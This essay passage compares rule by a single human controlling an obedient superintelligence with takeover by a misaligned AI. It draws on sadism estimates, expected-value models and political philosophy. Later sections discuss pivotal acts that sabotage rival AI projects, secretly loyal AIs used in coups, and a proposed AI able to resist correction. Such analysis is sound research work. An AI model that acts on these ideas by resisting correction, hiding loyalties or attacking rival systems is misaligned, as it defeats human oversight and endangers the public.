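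People hurt one another for many reasons, including revenge, envy, jealousy, sadism and a belief that their victims deserve it. Davidson expects AIs to have far fewer of these motives, because developers will try not to encourage them and an AI with alien goals would have no reason to want anyone to suffer. Torture also doesn't help achieve most goals.

The essay *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* argues more generally that hell is unlikely to come about by accident. (An exfohazard is information that does harm when widely known.) It treats alignment as the problem of writing human preferences into an AI, one bit at a time. Specifying a perfect world would take many thousands of bits. Specifying a hell would take about as many, because it requires the same detailed knowledge of what people love and fear, used for the opposite purpose. If specifying either one took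 1,000 yes-or-no choices, an AI with randomly chosen goals would have that goal with a probability of 2^−1000, or about 10^−301. Developers with poor alignment tools would therefore almost certainly get an AI with neither goal, which would kill everyone quickly.

If developers can direct an AI to create a utopia, they can direct it to create a hell just as easily. An obedient superintelligence removes nearly all of the danger of creating a hell by mistake, but somebody could still order one. According to the essay, most people who had to decide the whole future on the spot would choose something incoherent and "worse than annihilation", and even the decent ones would probably be glad to do something monstrous to rapists or billionaires.

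That judgement rests on examples of historical persecution and on the author's impression of other people, so it deserves much less confidence than the argument about bits. People who say that billionaires deserve to suffer mostly don't hurt them when they get the chance. The argument about bits also has a gap, because AIs trained on human writing may not be so easy to direct toward an arbitrary goal, as a commenter on the essay suggested. Such an AI might willingly help build a utopia but refuse to build a hell. This would be a welcome safeguard, but it would also mean that the ruler did not have sole control.

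Slight cruelty could matter as much as slight kindness. Another LessWrong commenter observed that powerful people have urges besides charity, including the wish to dominate others, and that great inequality would make these easier to act on too. A ruler who wanted to be adored as a rescuer might create miserable people to rescue.

### How many people are that cruel?

Psychologists usually study cruelty through the "dark tetrad", which is the dark triad plus sadism. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on measuring these traits, stresses that they lie on a continuum and can exist alongside sincere moral convictions, so people who have them can be hard to recognise. A person who enjoys seeing a rude driver get a fine is slightly sadistic, but nobody would expect that person to build a hell, so any count of cruel people depends on where one draws the line.

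One optimistic LessWrong user, who works on keeping AI systems correctable, guessed that only about 1% of people have so little empathy relative to their sadism that they wouldn't share even almost unlimited wealth. In a similar discussion, a commenter estimated that 99% of humanity and about 95% of those who control advanced AI projects have more empathy than sadism. The commenter hoped that power and sadism don't go together, except in dictatorships.

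A critic in that discussion found the estimates bewildering. The critic put narcissism at very roughly 6% of people and sadism at 4%, and guessed that 8–10% have at least one such trait once psychopathy is included. The critic also guessed that more than half of all people would misuse such power from the start or become corrupt, and that more than half of the rest would ruin things by mistake, which would leave fewer than one person in four as a safe choice.

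Both sides were guessing, because personality surveys can measure how many people enjoy others' pain in ordinary life, but not how many would order it on a vast scale. The 1% guess also combines people who would refuse to share anything, which would make the future worth about zero, with people who would torture others, which would make it much worse than zero. If only a tenth of that 1% would torture others, the chance of the worse outcome would be one in a thousand.

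Many people who are not sadists could also want others to suffer, out of revenge or a belief in righteous punishment. In the survey described in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, researchers also asked whether we should create hell for evil people if it didn't exist. Using the same kind of checks as for the question about creating unbearable pain, they found that 11–14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan agreed, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. People have long taken satisfaction in such punishment. Althaus quotes Thomas Aquinas, the most influential theologian of medieval Catholicism, who wrote that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked".

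Althaus worries more about people like this than about selfish ones, because they would not easily bargain away suffering that they consider good. He sees some hope because some people with cruel urges dislike them and would get rid of them if they could, and a superintelligence might help. But others see empathy as a weakness and would not want to change.

### How bad would the worst rulers have to be?

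Suppose 99% of random rulers produce a future worth +0.3, on a scale where an empty universe is worth 0 and the best possible future is worth 1. The other 1% produce one worth −x. The expected value is then

0.99 × 0.3 − 0.01x = 0.297 − 0.01x,

which turns negative once x exceeds 29.7. If the cruel rulers' futures are worse than that, an AI that empties the universe is the better bet, even though only one ruler in a hundred is cruel.

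If a share p of rulers is cruel, the limit is 0.3(1 − p)/p.

| Share of rulers who are cruel | Expected value is negative if x exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 299.7 |
| 1% | 29.7 |
| 4% | 7.2 |
| 10% | 2.7 |

Here too, someone who seized power is riskier than someone chosen by lottery. The critic guessed that the odds of being a psychopath or narcissist are about five times higher among people who end up in charge of advanced AI than in the general population, but wasn't sure this applied to sadism. If it did, the limit for a 1% share would fall from 29.7 to 5.9. The optimists' guess that 5% of the people in charge of AI projects are more sadistic than empathetic gives a limit of 5.7.

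Whether x could be 30 depends partly on how one compares pain with pleasure. Some people hold that the worst suffering is as bad as the greatest happiness is good. On that view x can't be more than 1, and the expected value stays positive unless more than 23% of rulers would devote the entire universe to torture. Nobody thinks such rulers are that common. But many people would refuse an hour of the worst possible pain even in exchange for a hundred hours of bliss. They might say that the worst suffering is at least 100 times as bad as the greatest happiness is good, in which case x could be far above 30.

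Even so, a cruel ruler would have to be cruel on a huge scale. If suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness, the ruler would have to devote about 30% of the universe's resources to causing suffering before x reached 29.7. An ordinary sadist probably wouldn't, because one person can watch only so many victims, and the pleasure of hurting people seems to level off much as the pleasure of owning palaces does. Revenge is usually limited to a list of enemies. The ruler most likely to cause suffering on that scale is one who considers punishment a matter of justice, and so wants to punish every sinner, however many there are and however far away they live.

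Scale matters less to someone who cares mainly about the people alive today. There are only eight billion of them, so a ruler could torture a third of them with almost none of the universe's resources. Many of the milder rulers would also be worth much more than 0.3 to people now alive, and at 0.9 the limit for x would rise to 89.1. For someone who cares about using the whole universe well, 0.3 may be too high, because MacAskill puts the expected value of a surviving future at only 5–10% of its potential. At 0.05, the limit falls to about 5.

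History gives some support to the idea that a few terrible cases can outweigh everything else. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 each killed more than 100,000 people, and the ten worst account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths. The essay considers fanatical ideology a major cause of eight of those ten. It leaves out accidental famines, on the grounds that deliberate killing is better evidence of what people would do once technology let them do anything, and it acknowledges that many of its classifications are debatable. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) instead stresses personality, noting that narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic dictators were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. The two explanations overlap, since such people often lead fanatical movements.

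Nearly all of this violence came from people who had gained power in the usual ways, so we can't use it to estimate how many lottery winners would be equally bad. It does suggest that those who were would do far more damage than the typical bad ruler.

For people who give pain and pleasure similar weight, the comparative claim probably holds despite the risk of a cruel ruler. It is much less secure for those who think preventing extreme suffering matters most, and Althaus says his own concerns carry far more weight from their point of view. The acceptability claim is harder to defend on either view, because someone can believe the lottery has a positive expected value and still refuse to expose eight billion people to a one-in-a-hundred chance of extreme suffering.

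### Would the ruler ever go away?

Until now, even the worst tyrants have died. Stalin's successors began to release prisoners from his camps within weeks of his death, and China abandoned many of Mao's policies within a few years of his death. This has made tyranny far less harmful in the long run. Suppose a ruler creates a hell 100 times as bad as the best possible world is good, but dies after 20 years, and civilisation lasts a billion years. If the best possible world has a value of 1, the hell lowers the average value of the future by 100 × 20/1,000,000,000, or 0.000002. If the ruler never dies, the hell lowers it by the full 100.

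A dictator's death does not always end the regime. North Korea's rulers have passed power from father to son twice. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that the regime has caused only a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, but most of its 26 million people live in poverty and fear. They can at least hope that an heir will be different, which they could not do under a ruler who never died.

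Some of Davidson's commenters thought that a human takeover would be easier to recover from than an AI takeover, because a human is mortal, needs sleep, wants affection and can have a change of heart. Others replied that a superintelligence could remove most of these weaknesses, and that anyone who had seized power would surely ask it how to stay in power. The exception is a change of heart, which the superintelligence couldn't easily prevent without the ruler's agreement. But a fanatic who feared losing their faith might order it to do so.

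The victims might also be unable to escape through death. Death has always limited what a torturer could do to someone, but a ruler who wanted sinners to suffer forever could have the superintelligence keep them alive, and could create new people to suffer with them.

Estimates of how likely any regime is to last forever vary widely. Stephen Clare, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance that totalitarians will end up ruling the whole world forever at roughly 1 in 30,000. Discussing Clare's article, Althaus agrees that control of the whole world is very unlikely. But he thinks there may be more than a 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will hold a significant part of the universe and cause astronomical suffering there without end. His reason is that autocracies already produce perhaps a fifth of the world's economic output and often cooperate with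 one another, though he says he hasn't thought much about the number. Both estimates also depend on whether such a regime arises at all, so they don't measure how likely a person who already had sole control would be to turn out cruel.

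## Could people accept rule by one kind person?

Suppose the lottery goes as well as anyone could hope. The retired bus driver wins again, but this time she bans nothing. She ends disease and poverty, the newspapers print what they like, and anyone who wants to leave for another star may go. She never becomes cruel or careless. Someone who judges a future only by how well people live in it would find little to criticise. Many political philosophers would still object, because everyone's freedom would depend on her continuing to allow it.

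### Does a kind master leave people free?

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, understands freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power, even if they use it kindly. The idea goes back to the ancient Romans, who considered a slave unfree even if his master let him do whatever he liked, because he still depended on his master's will.

On the more familiar view of Isaiah Berlin, a twentieth-century philosopher, a choice is free when all the doors in front of a person are open, including those they don't want to use. (If only the preferred door counted, prisoners could free themselves by learning to enjoy prison.) In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut a door at will. The doorkeeper may be friendly, and may even not want the power, but people still get through only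 because the doorkeeper lets them.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives more exact conditions. Someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Someone dominates a choice by having the power to interfere more or less at will. This becomes domination of the whole person when it extends to basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. For the bus driver, the argument goes like this:

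1. One person dominates another if she can interfere with the other's basic liberties at will, whether or not she ever does.
2. A ruler with sole, secure control of a superintelligence can do this to everyone.
3. So she dominates everyone, however kind she is.
4. A society in which one person dominates everyone else is unacceptable.

The argument doesn't depend on the bus driver behaving badly, so evidence of her kindness doesn't answer it. Its last premise is the controversial one, and Pettit's "eyeball test" helps to explain it. Free people can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere. Suppose a neighbour disagrees with the bus driver over dinner, and she only laughs. His home, his health and his children's safety still depend on her goodwill, so he has a reason to be tactful that she doesn't.

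Pettit's test is whether people who dislike a law can see it as tough luck and not as the work of a will that is hostile or indifferent to them. He thinks they can do so only if they have an equal share in controlling the government. The bus driver's subjects had an equal chance of becoming ruler but no control after the draw, and a slave isn't free just because a fair draw decided who owns him. A defender might argue that the lottery was fair and the losers simply had bad luck, but that wouldn't meet Pettit's test.

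The best reply is that any secure single power has the same defect, including a well-aligned AI. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, accepts this and applies Pettit's theory to a superintelligence that wishes people well. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, remarked that machines might keep us as pets if we were lucky, and Sparrow answers that we would still be pets even if our owners were kind. Even if the AI would never want to harm anyone, it could do so if it wanted to, so people would still depend on its wishes. They would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

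Non-domination therefore gives no reason to prefer a kind AI to a kind human, or the reverse. A misaligned AI that kills everyone leaves nobody to dominate, so a person who cared only about minimising domination would have to prefer human extinction to rule by the bus driver. Pettit doesn't have to accept this, because he recognises other values. He also says that freedom from actual interference can help us compare regimes that do equally badly on domination. By that measure, a bus driver who bans nothing is much better than one who bans political parties.

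The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit discusses, has a rival theory that does distinguish a human ruler from an AI. He thinks the more serious complaint is subordination, which means standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. He thinks only individual human beings can subordinate anyone, because he considers it close to a category mistake to rank a person below a collective body. An AI is presumably not a human being in the relevant sense either, so living under one might be unfree and dangerous, but it wouldn't make anybody another person's inferior. If this is right, a human ruler wrongs people in a way that an equally kind AI doesn't.

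However, subordination also depends on how people treat the power. Pettit takes Kolodny's account to imply that a stronger party can end subordination by refusing to use or endorse their power, although this would not end domination. A bus driver with superintelligence who gave no orders and let nobody bow to her might subordinate no one, but only if eight billion people neither feared her nor felt grateful for her restraint, which is a lot to expect.

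### Can anyone be free of other people's goodwill?

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that nobody can have the freedom Pettit describes. Citizens can keep a government in check only if they can combine against it, but then they can also combine against any one person. Simpson imagines a Dalit, a member of India's lowest caste group, who takes water from a well shared with higher castes. Within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits for this. Now everyone in the village has sincerely rejected caste, and he pumps his water without thinking about it. But only the villagers' convictions protect him, and on Pettit's view a slave whose master has good convictions is still a slave. Simpson concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue.

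This is a strong objection to treating non-domination as all or nothing. It also helps the bus driver a little, since depending on someone's goodwill turns out to be normal. But it matters how many people would have to turn hostile. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of doing so, independently of everyone else. Someone with a single master then faces a 5% risk. If there are three masters and it takes two to do any harm, the risk is

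3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007,

or about 0.7%. Strictly, this measures danger, and for Pettit a very unlikely abuse of power can still count as domination. Hostility also spreads from one neighbour to the next, so the true difference is smaller. Still, the man at the well can hope that some villagers will defend him or that the next village will take him in, while nobody could defend the bus driver's subjects against her. Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, and hers would be about as complete as domination can be.

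In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) questions whether people should want to avoid domination whatever the consequences. He points out that Sparrow's reasoning applies equally to God, yet many people would be glad if a perfectly good God existed. He then imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten its comforts. A superintelligence that could never act against human interests would let the attack go ahead, while one that could would stop it. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better. He would rather people were "optimally free", with as much freedom as they can have under a power that interferes only when this is right.

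Luck's argument justifies a ruler only if the ruler can reliably tell when to interfere, and Luck isn't confident that even a friendly superintelligence could. A randomly chosen human, who is neither perfectly good nor all-knowing, is a much weaker candidate. The bus driver might do better if she asked for advice and followed it.

### What would people become under a good despot?

John Stuart Mill makes a different complaint in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). People in Britain commonly said that despotism would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot. Mill grants the despot good laws, fair courts and light taxes, but points out that such a ruler would have to be all-seeing as well as good, since no ordinary king could supervise every official in every district. A superintelligence would remove this difficulty, so the bus driver is closer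 to Mill's imaginary despot than any real king was.

Mill then asks, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?" He argues that most people think hard about a subject only when their conclusions may have some practical effect. Only the despot has a real voice in public affairs, so everyone else stops thinking about them. People also come to care about things by acting on them, so those with nothing to do for their country stop caring about it and are left with private comforts and amusements. Mill holds that the main element of good government is the improvement of the people themselves, so he concludes that a government that keeps them passive has failed, even if it runs everything perfectly.

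The premises about people's minds are factual claims, and Mill supports them mostly with broad impressions of history. There is some truth in them, since people quickly lose interest in being consulted when the boss has already decided. But private life may offer more than Mill allows. A person with no say in government could still raise a family, run an orchestra or spend two hundred years on number theory. A superintelligence might also make people passive without any despot, because even voters in a perfect democracy could get used to leaving everything to it. But those voters could decide to change that, while the bus driver's subjects would need her permission.

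She could give that permission and leave most choices to others, which is the best reply to Mill. Mill himself considers that a despot might allow a free press, let towns run their own affairs and consult an elected council, and he agrees that this would remove a considerable part of the harm. But he argues that people who are free to form opinions will eventually form one that the ruler dislikes. If the ruler defers to them, he is no longer a despot; otherwise, he must either suppress them or enter a lasting conflict that Mill expects him to lose. Meanwhile, the people hold their liberty "on sufferance" and remain "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master".

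Mill thought that a people who had learned to think for themselves would demand control of their own affairs and most likely get it. With superintelligence, the bus driver would never have to give in. Her subjects could debate, vote and petition indefinitely, and she could still overrule them on the question they cared about most. Because criticism couldn't threaten her, she might tolerate it more easily than Mill's despot, but it also couldn't force her to change anything.

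Leaving choices to others therefore goes a long way towards meeting Mill's concern about character. People who run their own schools, courts and cities get the practice he wanted them to have, even if the ruler could in theory take it away. Pettit objects to the ruler having that power at all, so leaving choices to others does much less to meet his concern.

Mill also claims that, in a fairly advanced country, a good despotism does more harm than a bad one. He thought the mild rule of Augustus had sapped the Romans' spirit, so they did not rebel against the harsher Tiberius. His argument seems wrong for a ruler with a superintelligence. Nobody could successfully rebel against her, however spirited they were, so her subjects would lose little by having a kind ruler instead of a cruel one.

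### Who would correct the ruler's mistakes?

A kind ruler may also have mistaken moral views. Everyone probably holds some views that later generations would find appalling, and nobody can be sure which ones. People have often discovered such errors because someone disagreed, lived differently and persuaded others. A sole ruler decides how far anyone may act on their disagreement, so her errors can last as long as she rules.

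In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago. A kind Roman might have fed his slaves well and freed his favourites in his will, but he probably wouldn't have thought of abolishing slavery. A kind person treats others well by the standards they already have, but kindness doesn't necessarily help them see what is wrong with those standards.

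The best reply is that the bus driver, unlike any Roman, would have a superintelligence to advise her. It could correct her factual mistakes immediately, and she could order it to look for moral ones. She could also ask it to set up many different societies and report on how their members fared. This would be far better than relying on her own opinions. But she would still decide which experiments to allow and which results counted as success, and an adviser that had learned to please her might not mention the worst problems.

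Variety helps because it gives people more chances to notice an error. If each of n independent societies has a probability p of seeing through some moral mistake, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each society has a 5% chance of finding an improvement, there is a 92% chance that at least one of fifty will find one. The others can then learn from any that succeed. This works only if the societies are independent and people elsewhere recognise the improvement. If all fifty consult the same superintelligence, they might all make the same mistake.

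The same formula also shows the danger of variety. If each of the fifty societies has a 5% chance of becoming cruel, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. With societies of equal size, the expected share of people living under cruelty is 5%, the same as under a single ruler with a 5% chance of turning cruel. But if the single ruler turns cruel, everyone suffers and has nowhere to flee. With fifty societies, some people will very likely suffer, but their neighbours can shelter refugees or put pressure on the government responsible.

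Carlsmith also notes that people have never shared exactly the same values, and that many of us might dislike what our neighbours would do as superintelligent dictators. We live together anyway, under a balance of power that involves "a heavy dose of not having to find out". Someone can be on excellent terms with a colleague whose ideal universe would horrify them, because the colleague will never get to create it. Ethical norms help keep the peace, but so do laws, incentives and limits on what any one person can do.

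A commenter on his essay observed that sharing power with people who have different values needn't leave even a selfish person worse off. If the world's population grew from 800 million to 8 billion, each person's share of power would fall by nine-tenths on average, but few people would expect to be better off in the smaller world. The commenter acknowledged that the comparison works less well if the newcomers want to fight everyone else.

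Carlsmith doesn't think dividing power is enough. A world of competing AIs, some wanting staples and others thumbtacks, would have no dictator but might also contain nothing good. Decent people also need enough power to protect themselves. A kind ruler could protect them, which is an advantage over a world where the strongest groups do as they like. But it is hard to get that protection without also giving the ruler the final say on everything.

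### Would a decent ruler give the power away?

Mill allows one exception to his case against despots. A people in desperate trouble may accept a temporary dictator, provided he uses all his power to remove the obstacles to their freedom. His examples are Solon of Athens and Pittacus of Mytilene. Solon cancelled debts that had driven citizens into slavery and gave Athens new laws in the early sixth century BC. He then gave up power and went abroad for ten years so that nobody could press him to change the laws. His reforms did not stop Peisistratus from making himself tyrant about thirty years later.

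The bus driver would face a worse version of this problem. If she stopped giving orders, her superintelligence would still be there, and the next person to control it might be much less kind. Before stepping down, she would need to set basic protections, such as enough resources for everyone, a ban on torture and a right to leave any community. She would also need to make sure nobody could use the superintelligence to remove those protections.

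Soares suggests a similar sequence for people who build the first superintelligence. He thinks a small group may have to use it to stop others from destroying the world, and that the group should then take its time and hand the question of what to do with the universe to a healthy process that allows moral growth. He expects that most people would rather leave room for moral progress than lock in their current opinions.

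Soares is optimistic partly because he thinks people competent enough to solve alignment are also more likely to see why they shouldn't impose their own values. A lottery winner would not have shown that competence. She might still be glad to give up power, since ruling everyone forever is a frightening responsibility and many people would rather go back to their friends. But her kindness would also give her reasons to keep some of it. Luck's story about the attack on the aliens is an argument for keeping a veto, and a new government would always fail to protect some child.

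She might decide to wait until people were ready. Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, find such a plan in Mill's work. Mill sometimes favoured undemocratic rule as a stage on the way to democracy, during which an enlightened despot would cultivate the virtues people needed to govern themselves. The risk is that the despot also judges when people are ready. British officials long claimed to be preparing India for self-government, but Britain left only after Indians had organised for decades to demand it. The bus driver's subjects could make the same demand, but they would have no way to pressure her.

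Waiting is dangerous even if she is sincere. Suppose that each year she has a probability a of handing over power and a probability c of turning permanently cruel instead. The chance that she hands over power before turning cruel is

a/(a + c).

If c is one in a thousand, as in the earlier example, her chance of handing over power in time is 99% when a is 10%, but only 50% when a is also one in a thousand.

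### Could she bind herself?

Until a kind ruler gives up power, she can only promise to do so. Most promises are credible partly because the other side can sue, retaliate or warn everyone else if they are broken. When Charles II of England suspended repayments to his bankers in 1672, they could do little about it, and he was far weaker than a ruler with a superintelligence. If nobody can hold her to her promise, people can learn from it what she intends now, but they have no protection if she changes her mind.

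She could make her promise binding by irrevocably ordering the superintelligence to refuse certain later commands, which could also guard against corruption by power. The superintelligence would have to stop her from building a second AI without these limits, and her subjects would depend on how it interpreted its instructions. Sparrow warns that a machine with fixed motives may come to see people's interests differently than they do. Over a million years, the machine would have to apply even a simple-sounding order, such as one to protect free speech, to kinds of communication nobody has imagined yet.

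On Pettit's theory, only an agent can dominate people, so a safeguard that isn't an agent could protect them without dominating them. If it made certain abuses impossible, it would limit people as a mountain range does, without putting them under anyone's will. This is harder to say of a superintelligence that has to exercise judgement, because it seems more like an agent.

Dividing control would avoid dependence on a single guardian. The bus driver could give keys to the superintelligence to a hundred trustees from different countries and require 67 of them to approve any major order. No individual could then rule alone, but as Simpson would point out, any 67 trustees could still rule together. She could instead give every region its own superintelligence and destroy the original. This would restore something like the balance of power Carlsmith describes, along with the risks of war that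 her rule had ended.

People would also need to know that she had really given up power. She might have kept a secret copy of the superintelligence or a hidden password, and a fake abdication could look exactly like a real one. On Pettit's account, nobody could dominate others through a password that everyone had forgotten, since people can't use a power at will if they don't know they have it. She could erase her own memory of the password, but someone else might find it later. It would be safer to let independent groups build their own AI systems and inspect hers before she gave up her veto. Even then, she could stop the process at any point before the last step, so it would depend on her goodwill until then.

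If power-sharing is irreversible, so are any mistakes in its design. A ruler who wrote a detailed constitution that nobody could amend would be much like the Romans who locked in their morals. As a compromise, Pettit suggests that people in ordinary states should be able to amend the basic framework, but not in a way that lets one group take power over the rest. Freedom of thought, speech and association would have special protection, and changing those protections might require a supermajority in a referendum. A superintelligence could enforce limits like these more reliably than any court, though it too would need protection against capture.

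Even under this arrangement, the bus driver would have some influence over the future, because no procedure is neutral between all values. She would have to decide, for instance, who gets to vote. If digital minds can copy themselves, giving every mind a vote would let anyone win a referendum by making billions of copies, but denying copies a vote might leave billions of people living under laws they had no say in. She couldn't settle this by referendum, because someone would first have to decide who could vote in it.

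## Does the comparison favour building AI that obeys one person?

A researcher decides whether to work on making AI obedient, a company decides whose orders its AI will follow, and a government decides whether to let the company continue. Nobody is trying to build either of the futures in the comparative claim, but people making these decisions tend to find the claim reassuring. If even a stranger chosen by lottery would rule better than a misaligned AI, making AI obedient seems worthwhile whoever gives the orders, and a company that distrusts its rivals may feel entitled to build obedient AI first.

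The comparison is not enough to justify building AI that obeys one person. The person giving the orders may be very different from someone chosen by lottery, and there may be better options than the two futures being compared.

### Who would the first powerful AIs obey?

One alignment researcher on LessWrong expects the first AIs that exceed humans to take orders from a few people, because the people who run AI projects like power and, almost by definition, prefer their own values to the average of everyone's. Obedience also looks easier to train than good values. Developers can tell an obedient AI to stop while they correct a mistake, but an AI that acts on its own idea of the good may not let them. The researcher thinks even a weak version of this argument would give the people in charge an excuse to build the obedient AI they wanted anyway.

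If this is right, the character of a few people matters a lot. One commenter asked which leaders of the top AI companies are clearly not psychopaths, narcissists, pathological liars or political extremists, and thought anyone considering a job at one should want to know.

The researcher does not expect one of these people to rule straight away. To stay in sole control, the first project would need to carry out a pivotal act, an act that stops everyone else from building a rival system. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first powerful system could hack and sabotage other projects but probably couldn't disable them all at once, and the attempt might start a nuclear war, so its owners might not dare to try. More and more people would then acquire AIs that can improve themselves, and any of them could tell their AI to hide, build factories underground and strike when it was ready. The researcher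 compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that many players play only once, in which everyone does better if nobody attacks but each player fears being attacked first.

Suppose 1% of owners would attack the others. The chance that at least one would attack is about 5% with five owners and 63% with a hundred. The fight would select whoever was most willing to attack, so even if a lottery had handed out the AIs, the eventual ruler would be someone who seized power, not a typical owner.

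A critic found the argument inconsistent, reasoning that if whoever attacks first wins, the first project could simply attack, so a pivotal act can't be very hard. Others answered that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, and that the worst person involved might carry it out. Another commenter doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside biotechnology. Some also hoped that every owner would have superhuman advice, which would presumably include a warning that the race was heading for disaster and a proposal for a deal. That would help with frightened owners, but less with an owner who expected to win.

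After the discussion, the researcher thought that humanity might survive for a while if only a handful of governments had such systems. The researcher mainly hoped that the first people to talk to a superhuman AI would be alarmed enough to halt further development, share the benefits widely, and use their obedient AI to work out how to build one with good values. The researcher had also written that they were unsure whether to keep helping with alignment before its likely consequences were clearer.

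### Can obedience itself be the catastrophe?

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that intent alignment, which makes AI obey its operator, is itself a catastrophic risk. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between transition risks, which arise during a move from one state of affairs to another, and state risks, which last as long as the new state of affairs does. Misalignment is mostly a transition risk, because it nearly disappears once developers know how to achieve intent alignment. Obedient AI creates a state risk, because its operator may change or may lose control of it to someone worse.

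Suppose that misalignment carries a one-off 30% chance of catastrophe, and that obedient AI carries a 0.5% chance every year. The probability of avoiding catastrophe for t years with obedient AI is

0.995^t,

which falls to 70% after about 71 years. From then on, the small yearly risk has done more damage than the large one-off risk. These figures are invented, and a ruler who never died or lost control would remove part of the yearly risk, since there would be no successors. The ruler could still change for the worse.

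Obedience could also lead back to misalignment. A dictator who tired of dealing with every threat personally might give the AI more and more freedom to act, and eventually be unable to take it back.

The usual democratic answer would be to let only elected leaders use such a system, under strict rules. In the forum argument, this is like having a police force that puts the leader's wishes above the law. If the leader broke the rules, the AI would not resist, and anyone who tried to enforce them would have to face the AI.

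The alternative it proposes is AI that no individual can fully command. Such a system would serve human welfare and respect rights, but resist anyone who tried to seize it for themselves, much as a constitutional court or a university with academic freedom is supposed to. It would probably have some preferences of its own, which people would have to put up with.

A programmer trying to repair an AI may look much like a tyrant trying to capture it, because both want to change what it does. An AI that can resist the tyrant may therefore also be able to resist the programmer, so the proposal requires its designers to get the AI's values roughly right before they lose the ability to correct them. Its proponent accepts that hurrying to build such a system would be very dangerous if misalignment is the larger risk.

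Building an obedient AI first and converting it later would keep the chance to correct errors. But copies of the obedient AI might spread in the meantime, and its owners would have to give up a great deal of power when nobody could make them, which is the same difficulty the bus driver's subjects faced.

### Average worlds and close calls

Commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed about whether someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare average worlds or only those where alignment barely succeeds or barely fails. The commenter who preferred the narrower comparison called the distinction a nitpick, but it can reverse the answer.

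Suppose there are three kinds of world. In easy ones, the AI obeys one person whether or not anyone does extra alignment work. In hard ones, it disobeys either way and has alien goals. In close ones, it obeys only if someone does the extra work, and an AI that narrowly fails to be obedient keeps some human values. The best possible future is worth 100 and an empty universe is worth 0.

| Kind of world | Probability | Value if one person rules | Value if the AI rules |
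|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 5 | Does not happen |
| Close | 20% | 5 | 10 |
| Hard | 40% | Does not happen | 0 |

Without the extra work, AI rules in the close and hard worlds. The average value of those worlds is

(0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 0)/0.6 ≈ 3.3.

The average world under a human ruler is worth 5, so the comparison of averages favours the human. But the extra work affects only the close worlds, where it replaces a future worth 10 with one worth 5. It changes the expected value of the future by

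0.2 × (5 − 10) = −1.

The comparative claim is true in this example, because a human ruler is worth more than an AI with alien goals. But the claim doesn't help the researcher, who can do nothing about the worlds in which the AI would have alien goals.

The close worlds could also strengthen the case for alignment work. Soares warned that a mind which cares about conscious experience can create far worse things than squiggles. If an AI that nearly obeyed were worth −10, the average AI-ruled world would be worth −3.3, which is 8.3 points below the human-ruled world, but alignment work would gain 15 points in each close world. The decision depends heavily on how AIs that narrowly miss obedience would behave, and there is very little evidence about that.

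The commenter who preferred the close calls added that alignment work might also improve the AIs that end up in control. In the example, research that raised the value of the hard worlds from 0 to 3 would add 1.2 to the expected value of the future without making any AI more obedient. Alignment work includes teaching an AI to follow orders and teaching it to care about people, but someone who accepts these numbers should want only the work that teaches it to care.

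### A third outcome

Both of these comparisons assume that somebody takes over. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, treat takeover by a small group as something to prevent. They worry about leaders who replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal to those leaders, AIs that appear to serve their company or government but are secretly loyal to one person, and officials who keep the best systems for themselves. They think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

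An attempted human coup could make an AI takeover easier, which weakens any defence of the coup as a way to prevent one. Anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI with much of that power, and can't easily have other people keep it under control at the same time. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* also thought that such coups would mostly replace futures in which nobody takes over.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that nobody takes over, a 30% chance that an AI does and a 10% chance that a person does, and that these futures are worth 40, 0 and 5 respectively. If the chance of a human takeover rises by ten percentage points, the effect on expected value depends on which other outcomes become less likely.

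| What the extra human takeovers replace | Change in expected value |
|---|---|
| Only AI takeovers | +0.5 |
| Both other outcomes, in proportion | −2.2 |
| Only futures without a takeover | −3.5 |

The human coup is an improvement only if there is more than a seven-in-eight chance that AI would otherwise take over. Someone who thought futures without a takeover would be little better than dictatorship would get a different threshold, but would have to argue for that view separately.

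The same commenter pointed out that a successful human coup would be evidence that alignment was working, because the AIs were able to take over a country and handed it to the person who gave the orders. That weakens the plotter's excuse, because the better the AI obeys, the less likely it was to take over by itself.

### Sharing control

To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They also recommend that governments oversee these projects more closely and avoid relying on a single supplier. If a coup needed three systems to cooperate, and each independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that all three would cooperate would be one in a thousand. The chance could be higher if all three developers used the same training methods, because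 one trick might work on every system.

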